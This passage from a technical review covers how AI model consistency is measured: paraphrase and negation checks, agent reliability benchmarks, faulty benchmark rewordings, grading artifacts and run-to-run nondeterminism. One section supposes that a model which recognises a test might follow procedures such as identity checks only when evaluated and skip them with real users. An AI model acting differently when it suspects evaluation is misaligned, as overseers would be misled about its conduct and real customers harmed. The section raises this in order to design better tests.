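A model that forecasts 50% for everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It fails the condition check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. That may help explain why failures of the condition check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting errors across the models tested on the website questions. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on another set based on news articles. More capable models tend to be better at both forecasting and logic, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model consistent would improve its forecasts.

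Attempts to do that have had little success. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules. This made the model more consistent on those rules, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

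Logical checks also work outside forecasting. In chess positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board should not change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any person, changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. GPT-3.5 was asked to make bail decisions from criminal records. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail on the original record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse. Someone who couldn't judge the individual decisions could still see both kinds of error.

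### What to compare when an agent acts

An agent's response includes the state in which it leaves the world, the actions it took to get there and the explanation it gives. Here is an invented example in which a customer asks for a refund in three ways:

| Request | Agent's actions | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Find booking, check identity, refund | Refunded |
| Rewording 1 | Check identity, find booking, refund | Refunded |
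| Rewording 2 | Find booking, refund, check identity | Refunded |

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares final states. If two descriptions of a task should both lead to the same booked meeting, the agent passes when they do, whatever it did or wrote along the way. This suits tasks that can be done well in many ways. It would also pass all three runs above, although in the last one the agent paid out before identifying who was asking.

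Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compare actions across repeated runs of a task. One of their measures is based on how often each type of action occurs, so the three runs would count as identical. Another takes the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Each reworded run is two edits away from the original, so the run with the harmless change of order and the run with the dangerous one both score 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

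To tell them apart, a tester needs an explicit rule that the identity check comes first. Rabanser and colleagues do something similar in a separate safety measure, where a judge model checks the record of each run for violations such as a missing identity check. For most tasks, checking the final state and a few such rules is a better test than requiring the same actions every time.

Explanations are the weakest basis for judging consistency. An agent can describe the same action in many ways, and earlier research has found that a model's written reasoning often doesn't determine its answer.

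### Agents and reworded tasks

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven open models on 19 science and maths problems. Each problem came in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, reordered, lengthened, shortened, set in an academic context, set in a business context, and contrasted with a different scenario. The models solved the problems in writing and used no tools, so the study covers the reasoning an agent might do but not its actions.

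The score is the embedding similarity between a model's solution and a reference solution, and a response counts as stable if the score changes by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B was the most stable, at 79.6%, and gpt-oss-20b the least, at 27.0%. This method can easily miss a change in the final answer, since two solutions that differ only in the final number would have very similar embeddings. A correct solution can also score lower because it is worded differently. The percentages fit 152 comparisons, or 19 problems times eight versions, so they seem to include the unchanged version.

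de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are more fragile. Their results support this for Qwen3, where the larger model was stable in 69.7% of comparisons. But the larger Hermes model was more stable than the smaller one (67.1% against 50.7%), and so was the larger gpt-oss model (64.5% against 27.0%). Each model also answered each version only once, with partly random word choice and a limit of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, may have run out of space before reaching an answer.

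The contrasting version lowered every model's score, by 0.088 to 0.449 on average. The researchers acknowledge that this version doesn't strictly preserve the original meaning. A solution that discusses the added scenario would also resemble the reference less, even if its answer were right.

Rabanser and colleagues ran a larger study that used real agent tasks. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The agents attempted each task five times in its original wording, and GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task.

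Rewording affected some models much more than others, and the newest were generally only modestly better. Simulated tool failures and changes to data formats did little harm to most models. An agent may therefore recover when a tool stops responding but fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

The score for rewording is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Like other scores based on total accuracy, it misses changes that cancel out.

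Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency across repeated runs of the same wording by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. Five failures also score 1, but would score zero under pass^k. All the models had low or modest scores, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The study used one set of tools and instructions for each benchmark, so the same models might be more or less reliable in a different setup.

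### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a real user, and a consistency score can fail to detect this. The versions of a test item usually share the features that might reveal the test, such as an invented customer or an unusually tidy problem. A model that recognises one version will probably recognise the others, so it might check the customer's identity in every wording of a simulated refund request but skip the check in a real one. The academic and business versions used by de Zarzà and colleagues come closest to testing this, because one presents a problem as an exam question and the other as a task at work. Most models' scores hardly changed between them, but both versions were neat problems with a single solution, and the similarity score could have missed a different answer. A better test would compare an agent's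 actions on benchmark tasks with its actions on similar requests from real users. These requests would also include wording that no set of paraphrases fully covers.

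## Audits of benchmark items and of grading

A model may be marked right on one wording of a question and wrong on another because the rewording changed the question or because the grader misread one of the answers. Either problem can make models look less consistent than they are, and can also change which model ranks highest.

### Rewordings that change the question

If a number divides two other numbers, it also divides their sum. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o reword this theorem and told it to keep the logic exactly the same. GPT-4o wrote that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" of the two numbers. This is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. A model that answers "true" to the original and "false" to the rewording is right both times, but an invariance test counts the change as an inconsistency.

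FormInv asks models whether theorems like this one are true. The originals come from a library that the proof checker Lean has verified, and GPT-4o wrote the rewordings. To find faulty ones, Thomas and Thomas look for rewordings that most models get wrong after getting the original right. With nine models, at least six must fail. With four, at least three must. Models have different weaknesses, so a rewording that defeats nearly all of them is probably faulty. The audit costs less than $10. These are some of the faults that turned up:

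| Original | Rewording | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| If *a* divides *m* and *n*, it divides *m* + *n* | *a* divides the sum exactly when it divides each | The reverse is false |
| Zero divides *n* only when *n* is zero | *n* "is divided by zero" only when it is zero | Division by zero has no meaning |
| In ordered systems such as the real numbers, the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number | The same claim about any "number" | False for complex numbers |

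Two people read 15 rewordings that changed connecting words such as "if". They judged seven (47%) to be false in the same way as the first example, and the audit had flagged all seven. Without these items, the models' failure rate on this type of rewording fell from 22.2% to about 11%, so roughly half of the apparent weakness came from the benchmark. The 47% is a rough figure because, with only 15 items, the true share could be from about 25% to 70%, and the two readers agreed only moderately before discussing their differences.

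In *Say It Another Way* (2025), people accepted between 33% and 92% of machine-written rewordings, depending on the type of change and the model that made it. Rewordings had to sound realistic as well as keep the original meaning, so some of those rejected may have kept their meaning. For example, one reader rejected a story in which two people had "lingered behind" after a party instead of "stayed behind", and another reader accepted it.

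### Four items in MathCheck

Thomas and Thomas then audited another group's benchmark, MathCheck, introduced in *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (2024). MathCheck uses language models to rewrite GSM8K problems in several ways and has 3,096 items in 129 groups. The 2024 paper reported that 93% of the rewordings passed its check, but according to Thomas and Thomas, that check tested whether the language was plausible, not whether the logic was the same.

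The audit gave four models the original problem and one rewording from each group. It flagged four rewordings, or 3.1%. The table shows how many groups each model got right in both versions (the counts follow from the published percentages):

| Model | All 129 groups | Without the four flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
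| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth because it had answered three of the four flagged rewordings correctly. Before the audit, each model was one question ahead of the next, and afterwards GPT-4o was one question behind DeepSeek V3. A few doubtful items can therefore decide a close ranking, and gaps this small don't establish which order is right.

The rule also makes a drop in score like GPT-4o's likely. It removes items that at least three of the four models fail, so a model can lose credit only on items that the other three failed. Thomas and Thomas say that the broken items had inflated GPT-4o's score. That may be true, since another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the rewordings, and GPT-4o may be better at guessing what GPT-4 Turbo's clumsy phrases meant. But if GPT-4o read the problems more carefully than the other models did, the audit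 removed credit it had earned.

### What the audit misses and what it may discard

Thomas and Thomas also inspected 40 of the MathCheck groups by hand and found four errors, none of which the audit had flagged. In one original problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, or 498 pounds. The rewording gives Alex's weight as "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace", which Thomas and Thomas read as 998 pounds. The models still gave the answer in the key, so the audit did not flag the error. Another rewording changed "four times as old" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times, though many readers would take it to mean four. MathCheck therefore probably contains more than four faulty rewordings, but some of them would not mislead anyone.

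An audit of reworded benchmark items misses faults that leave the correct answer unchanged. Thomas and Thomas tested an audit by writing deliberately faulty rewordings of statements from university maths. It caught all eight that changed whether a statement was true, and it flagged none of the sound rewordings. It missed one faulty rewording because the original and reworded statements were both false.

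An audit can also make the opposite mistake and discard an item that exposes a real weakness the models share. One of the four flagged MathCheck problems originally involved half an hour a day for seven days at an hourly rate of 10, so the answer was 10 × 0.5 × 7 = 35. The rewording said 30 minutes a day, and all four models calculated 10 × 30 × 7 = 2,100. Thomas and Thomas classify this as a faulty item that had lost a unit. But if the rewording still made clear that the 10 was an hourly rate, 35 was correct, and a robustness benchmark should keep the question because every model failed to convert minutes into hours.

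FormInv's data include a similar case, the false statement that two sets A and B are equal whenever their overlap is A. If A contains only 1 and B contains 1 and 2, the overlap is A but the sets differ. Several models labeled the statement true, and Thomas and Thomas describe this as a shared error that their method can detect. The method therefore detects both shared mistakes and bad items but can't distinguish between them.

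How often this happens depends on whether models make the same mistakes. If each of four models had an independent 10% chance of failing a sound rewording, three or more would fail about one rewording in 270. If they all had the same weakness, they would all fail every rewording that exposed it. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge that models' errors are correlated, and they used models from five companies in their main tests to reduce the problem. But on MathCheck, two of the four models were versions of Claude.

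A flag therefore justifies having a person read the item, which takes a few minutes for four problems out of 129, but it is a weak reason to delete the item automatically.

Faulty rewordings are most harmful in benchmarks that select questions because a model answers them inconsistently. Choi kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered inconsistently across wordings, which is almost the opposite of discarding rewordings that most models fail. If 30 of 1,000 questions had a faulty rewording, and a model's results changed on all 30 and on 5% of the other 970, about 79 questions would qualify. Of those, 30 would have a faulty rewording, which raises the share from 3% to 38%.

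### When the scoring method creates the difference

Even when two versions of a question are equivalent, the scoring can make a model look inconsistent. Suppose the planet question asks for a one-letter reply:

| Model's reply | Exact match with "B" | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| B | right | right |
| The answer is B. | wrong | right |
| Mercury | wrong | right |
| C | wrong | wrong |

If a model answers "B" to one wording of a question and "The answer is B." to another, an exact-match program marks one of them wrong, although the model chose the same option both times.

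In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the sensitivity measured on benchmarks comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each question. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the request for an answer, but not the question. Four were small open models, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All seven models are well behind today's best.

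For multiple-choice questions, they compared two methods. Answer-likelihood scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write anything. This requires access to the probabilities, so they used it only for the open models. In the other method, the model wrote its answer and a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared it with the correct one.

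On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 0.28. With the judge model it was 0.005, or half a percentage point. Model rankings also became more stable, as these average rank correlations between pairs of templates show:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge model, same models |
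|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH row shows that a judge model isn't always necessary. The conventional method there was a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rankings of the four open models still varied a good deal. Adding the three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because they are much more accurate than the open models and rarely swap ranks with them.

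Hua and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to rigid scoring that marks correct answers wrong. This explanation fits exact matching better than likelihood scoring, in which the model writes no answer that could be misread. Their comparison changed both how the model answered and how it was graded. The fall from 0.28 to 0.005 is good evidence that likelihoods are a poor guide to what a model would write, but it doesn't measure how many written answers a strict grading program would have marked wrongly.

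### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies comes from the way testers score answers and not from a weakness in the models. Their own human-graded data support a narrower claim. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions always right or always wrong |
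|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| **All six** | | **73%** |

Hua and colleagues call this agreement high and say that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But the results for 80 of the 300 questions depended on the template, including almost half of the GPQA-Diamond questions. People did the grading, so grading by a judge model can't explain these changes. Random word choice probably can't explain many of them either, since the models always picked the most probable next word. The figures leave out questions on which one wrong answer replaced another.

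A steady average can hide changes in individual results. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy barely moved across 12 templates, yet 7 of the 50 questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. The average held steady because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Fewer questions change between two templates than across all 12, which give each question more chances to change. Hua and colleagues report an agreement score (Fleiss's kappa) of 0.77 for these questions. At Gemma-2's usual accuracy of 90%, this implies that two templates give different results on about 4% of questions, although their average scores typically differ by less than a point.

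Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that models' answers changed with the prompt while overall accuracy stayed stable. They worry that a benchmark measuring only accuracy doesn't distinguish a random guess from a false belief that the model repeats every time.

Hua and colleagues' results also don't cover rewording of the question itself. When Lunardi and colleagues reworded questions and tested 34 models on them, scores fell but rankings stayed fairly stable.

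### Correct answers in the wrong format

Some rewordings change the form of a reply more than its content. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, built PARACONSIST, a set of 150 requests with five rewordings each, and tested five small models. On tasks that asked for a single label or choice, only about 22% of the replies to reworded requests contained the correct label. Liu and Meng say that the other 78% were outside the set of permitted answers. Many were conversational prose.

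These two shares add up to 100% without a separate count of replies that gave a permitted but wrong label, so the 78% may include some of these ordinary mistakes. The result also depends on whether the rewordings repeated the request for a bare label, because a sentence was a reasonable reply if they didn't. Liu and Meng found that the type of task predicted these failures better than the choice of model did, which would fit either explanation.

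Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, did repeat the format instructions. They asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each reply had to contain the category, a supporting quotation of 5 to 10 words and three short phrases copied from the article. The table gives the share of replies that met every requirement:

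| Model | Original instructions | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 8.8% | 15.2% | 44.7% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 40.5% | 40.2% | 44.9% | 46.5% |

Under each of the three rewordings, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category as it had under the original instructions for 94% to 95% of the articles, so its understanding of the task had barely changed. Chance doesn't explain the collapse either, because when the researchers ran the original instructions three times, 91.4% of the articles had the same validity result every time.

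The rewordings may explain part of it. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly labelled a story about golf's Ryder Cup as sport but left out the brackets that JSON requires around a list. The original instructions and rewording 2 both ask for a "list" of three phrases. Rewordings 1 and 3 say only that the field must "contain" three, and Qwen2.5-7B failed only on these two. A programmer would know that JSON needs a list there, but the new wording removed a useful hint. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8B did badly on rewording 2 and fairly well on rewording 3.

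Replies also had a limit of 150 tokens, or around a hundred words, so a model that began with an explanation might have run out of space. Larger models have trouble with formats too. In *Joint Evaluation of Compliance, Planning, and Consistency under Paraphrase*, Bibra, Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek prompts with increasing numbers of formatting rules, and the models' average compliance scores were only 0.46 to 0.56.

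### When the format matters

If a person asks a chatbot for one letter and it replies "The answer is B.", the extra words hardly matter, but a program that expects one character may be unable to use the same reply. If an AI agent sends malformed JSON to a booking system, the booking may fail even though the agent picked the right flight. Format can also matter to people, for example when a text message has to fit within 160 characters.

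The harm from a format failure also depends on the software that reads the reply. The prompt required JSON and nothing else, but even with the original instructions, only 13.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies met that requirement. However, 98.6% contained JSON that a program could extract, so software that ignores surrounding text could have read nearly all of them. A program that detects a bad reply can also repair it or ask again, though Maiti and Chowdhury did not test this. The worst case is a program that misreads the reply without detecting the error and passes on a wrong value.

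Benchmark designers can use a judge model to check whether the tested model knew the answer, and exact matching to check whether other software could have used its reply. If they combine the two results in one score, users can't tell which kind of failure to expect.

### How Brittlebench grades answers

The latest version of Brittlebench partly avoids the problem that Hua and colleagues found, because it no longer uses likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions. The model gets the same instruction for every perturbation, which is to reason freely and then put its chosen letter inside an answer tag. A program reads only the tag, so the wording of the rest of the response doesn't affect the grade.

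However, a correct letter outside the tag still scores zero. This probably explains why Llama-3.1-8B scored below chance when its prompts contained solved examples and extra quotation marks. Replacing the quotation marks with a persona also left it below chance, at 16.16%. Missing tags are a less likely cause of the much smaller drops for Claude Opus 4.5, but only a count of missing tags for each perturbation could show whether they caused the drops.

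When Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps, they used a different rule and left out any question for which a program couldn't find the model's answer. A model that gave 70 readable answers to 100 questions, 63 of them right, would score 63% if missing answers counted as wrong but 90% if they were left out. Leaving them out would hide the inconsistency of a model that gives a readable answer to one version of a question but not to another.

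### Errors by judge models

A judge model can create instability as well as remove it. Hua and colleagues graded the ARC-Challenge answers a second time, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The results barely changed for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, whose standard deviation across templates was 0.020 when it graded its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded them. Its average accuracy was also slightly lower under its own grading. These figures are consistent with Gemini wrongly rejecting many of its own answers under one or two templates.

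Random errors by a judge distort measured consistency much more than measured accuracy. If a model is perfectly consistent and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 2% of its answers at random, the model's measured accuracy moves by at most 2 points. But if each question is asked with 12 templates, about 22% of questions (1 − 0.98¹²) would get at least one wrong verdict and so seem to change between right and wrong.

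Other errors make a model look more consistent than it is. A judge that accepted every answer would make any model look perfectly consistent, so low variation in a judge model's scores does not prove that the judge is good. Hua and colleagues checked their judge against people, and its verdicts closely matched the majority's. Judges can also contradict themselves. A language model asked which of several answers are correct, and later which are incorrect, may put the same answer in both groups.

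Judge models that check rewordings need the same scrutiny. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o rated the quality of its own paraphrases. Its ratings matched the rounded average of three experts' ratings 83% of the time, but nearly all of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so a judge that gave only high marks would often have agreed with them too. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the experts' was a moderate 0.45. The researchers had also added some deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, which are easier to spot than a subtle change of meaning.

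Testers can catch many grading errors by hand-grading only the questions with mixed verdicts. If a judge's mistake makes a question seem to change between right and wrong, that question will be among them. Testers would also need to read a sample of the questions with uniform verdicts, in case the judge has accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

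## Separating inconsistency from error and chance

A model can score badly on consistency just because it makes mistakes or because its answers to the same question vary, even when every rewording is sound and every grade is correct. Testers can separate these effects from sensitivity to wording, but this takes some arithmetic and more runs than most benchmarks use.

### How ordinary errors lower a worst-case score

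Worst-case accuracy counts an item as passed only if the model gets all *k* versions of it right. If the model gets each version right with probability *p*, and its errors on different versions are independent, it passes the item with probability p^k. A model with 95% accuracy would then pass 77% of items with five versions each and 60% of items with ten, even if the wording had no effect on its chance of answering correctly.

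FormInv, the set of reworded theorems, shows how large this effect can be. Thomas and Thomas tested nine models on 50 theorems and recorded each model's accuracy over all versions and the share of theorems it got right in every version. They put the number of rewordings at about six, so *k* = 6 in the prediction:

| Model | Accuracy | Predicted right in every version | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
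| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 0.86⁶ = 40% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 0.964⁶ = 80% | 82% |

A 10-point difference in accuracy is therefore enough to produce a 40-point difference in worst-case accuracy, and the observed difference is only 32 points. Thomas and Thomas got almost the same prediction (40.3 points) by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among all the items 10,000 times. They accept that most of the 32-point difference follows arithmetically from the difference in accuracy.

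Both models beat the prediction because their errors cluster on particular theorems. If all of Haiku's errors had fallen on the same theorems, it would have failed every version of 14% of the theorems and passed every version of the other 86%. Its actual score was 50%, between that 86% and the 40% expected from scattered errors. A score above p^k is a sign of consistency because it means a model that fails one wording of a theorem is more likely to fail another. Across the models, the excess averaged about 9 percentage points, and for six of the eight models in this analysis it was too large to attribute to chance.

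The exact size of the excess depends on *k*. The test had 366 items for 50 theorems, an average of 7.3 versions per theorem, including the original. With *k* = 7.3, the predictions fall to 33% and 77%.

### Counting flips only on known theorems

Thomas and Thomas also propose a Conditional Inconsistency Rate, which is the share of theorems a model gets wrong in at least one sound rewording, counting only those it got right in the original wording. To compare models on the same theorems, they used the 43 that every model got right in the original wording. Haiku failed at least one rewording of 18 of these (41.9%), and DeepSeek V3 did so for two (4.7%). On a larger set with 84 shared theorems, the rates were 41.7% and 9.5%.

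This measure excludes theorems that a model doesn't know, but a model still has to get every rewording right to avoid a flip. Accuracy on the 43 theorems ranged from 87% to 97% across the models. If errors were scattered at random, a model with 87% accuracy would fail at least one of six rewordings for 57% of the theorems, and a model with 97% accuracy would do so for 17%. A 10-point difference in accuracy could therefore produce a gap as large as the 37 points between Haiku and DeepSeek V3, which Thomas and Thomas describe as a gap that accuracy does not reveal.

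Every theorem in these tests is true, so a model that answered "true" to everything would have a Conditional Inconsistency Rate of zero. Like the "yes" model described earlier, it would look consistent only because it was biased. Thomas and Thomas checked for this by making each of the 50 theorems false with a subtle change, such as dropping a condition. They then reworded the false statements and gave both the true and false sets to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku. Haiku judged every wording correctly for 82% of the false statements but only 50% of the true ones. This suggests that unfamiliar wording makes Haiku more likely to answer "false", which lowers its score on true theorems and raises it on false ones.

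DeepSeek V3 was not part of that check. A smaller pilot used five false statements, each in five wordings. DeepSeek V3 answered "true" to eight of the 25 items, more than any of the other seven models, while Haiku answered "true" to two. Five statements are too few to be sure, but a tendency to answer "true" may explain part of DeepSeek V3's very low flip rate.

### Splitting variance between items and wording

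In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues instead ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from their wording. Give each right answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0. As before, θ is the share of an item's versions that the model gets right, and *A* is its accuracy over all versions of all items. The variance of the ones and zeros is A(1 − A), and it has two parts:

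item part = variance of θ between items = E[θ²] − A²

prompt part = average variance within an item = E[θ(1 − θ)] = A − E[θ²]

The E[θ²] terms cancel when the two parts are added, which leaves A − A², or A(1 − A). An item that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the prompt part, and one that it gets right in half the versions adds the most. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total:

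prompt share = E[θ(1 − θ)] / (A(1 − A))

This is the same quantity that Srikanth's team calculated from P_C.

Here are two invented models, each tested on four items with four versions per item:

| Versions right, by item | Wrong answers | Total variance | Prompt part | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 50%, 0% | 6 of 16 | 0.234 | 0.063 | 27% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 75% | 1 of 16 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 80% |

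The model with one wrong answer has by far the higher prompt share, although its results vary less with wording. Its share is high because it has no item that it always fails, so its results vary little for any other reason.

The prompt share is also related to p^k. Suppose we pick one of a model's wrong answers at random, then pick any version of the same item at random. The prompt share equals the chance that the model gets this version right, divided by its overall accuracy. A share of 100% therefore means that errors are scattered as the p^k rule assumes, and a share of 0% means that the model fails an item in every version or in none.

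Romanou and colleagues report a prompt share of roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than about 25% for the commercial ones. The share was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty explained most of the variation on ARC, TruthfulQA, LogiQA and MathQA. They interpret the high shares as saturation, meaning that many models have already mastered the content and differ mainly in how they handle the wording. As the 80% example shows, a few scattered errors can produce a high share on a nearly solved benchmark, so a high share doesn't mean that the model often changes its answers.

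Saturation is a weaker explanation for GPQA, because its questions are much harder than ARC's, and saturation alone would have given ARC the higher share. Guessing could explain GPQA's result, because a guess may change with every version of a question. A model that knows half the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would have a prompt share of 40%, and one that guesses every time would have a share of 100%. A high prompt share can therefore come from a test that is almost too easy or far too hard, and readers need the model's accuracy to tell which.

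Romanou and colleagues point out that harsher perturbations would automatically raise the share, and that it doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. The share also includes formatting failures.

### ProSA and POSIX

Two other scores measure sensitivity without dividing by the total variance. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's results on every pair of prompts for the same item. Its PromptSensiScore is the average share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. Twelve prompts make 66 pairs, so an item with a single wrong answer scores 11/66, or 0.167. Of the two invented models above, the one with six errors would score 0.167 and the other 0.125. The model with six errors therefore looks more sensitive on this measure, although it looks less sensitive when judged by the prompt share.

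On HumanEval's programming problems, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 79.8% and a PromptSensiScore of 0.15, compared with 70.8% and 0.07 for Llama3-70B. When Llama failed a problem, it tended to fail under every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved its hard problems under some prompts and not others. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because converting the published figures to prompt shares gives about 43% for GPT-4o and 16% for Llama. Some of GPT-4o's extra sensitivity comes from occasionally solving problems that Llama never solves, which most users would prefer to consistent failure.

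Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. They take the response *y* that a model gave to one prompt, *x*, and calculate how likely the model would have been to give it after a different prompt, *x*′:

|log(P(y given x′) / P(y given x))| / length of y

POSIX measures how much the logarithm of a response's probability changes when the prompt is reworded, divided by the response's length in tokens (words or parts of words). The index averages this over all pairs of prompts. If a ten-token response has a probability of 0.2 after the original prompt and 0.1 after a rewording, the natural logarithms differ by 0.69, so the result for that response is 0.69/10 = 0.069. POSIX needs no answer key, and it detects changes from one wrong answer to another, as well as losses of confidence that haven't yet changed the answer. But it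 requires the model's probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight small open models and found that template changes had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrases generally had the largest effect on open-ended requests. For Llama-3-8B, the multiple-choice figures were 1.11 for templates and 0.11 for paraphrases. A new template can change the form a model's answer is likely to take, such as "B" or "(B)", so part of this effect may come from format, as in the scoring problems that Hua's team found.

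### When identical runs disagree

Brittlebench runs each version of a question only once, so it can't separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. If a model had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on any run, whatever the wording, Brittlebench would give it a prompt share of 100%. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call their prompt part an upper bound.

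Much of the variation between runs is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so identical requests should get identical responses.

Models often respond differently to identical prompts, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

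The cause is rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process several users' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the software adds numbers. A model's response can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers used software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical. However, one test workload took 42 seconds with this software instead of 26, and people who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't apply the fix themselves.

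Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of hardware and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly any near 0 or 1. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, explains that reasoning models vary most because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that differences build up similarly over the turns of a conversation, and that models are still very unreliable at temperature zero.

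Rewording a question is likely to change many of the answers that would also change if the tester repeated the question verbatim. Zhuo and colleagues found that models were most sensitive to the prompt on the questions where they were least confident. Some of the answers that change after a rewording would therefore have changed even if the wording had stayed the same.

Before testing rewordings, a tester has to measure how much a model's answers vary when the same question is rerun, because any effect of wording has to exceed that variation. If a model has a 90% chance of getting a question right on each run, one of two identical runs will be right and the other wrong about 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If rewording such questions switched the model between right and wrong 20% of the time, the test would show almost no effect of wording.

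*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats of a prompt with perturbed versions at temperature zero. With exact repeats, the number of distinct outputs was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B. With perturbed prompts, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. Perturbation clearly had an effect, but a study without the exact repeats would have overstated it. These figures count differences in text, so many of the outputs may have given the same answer in different words.

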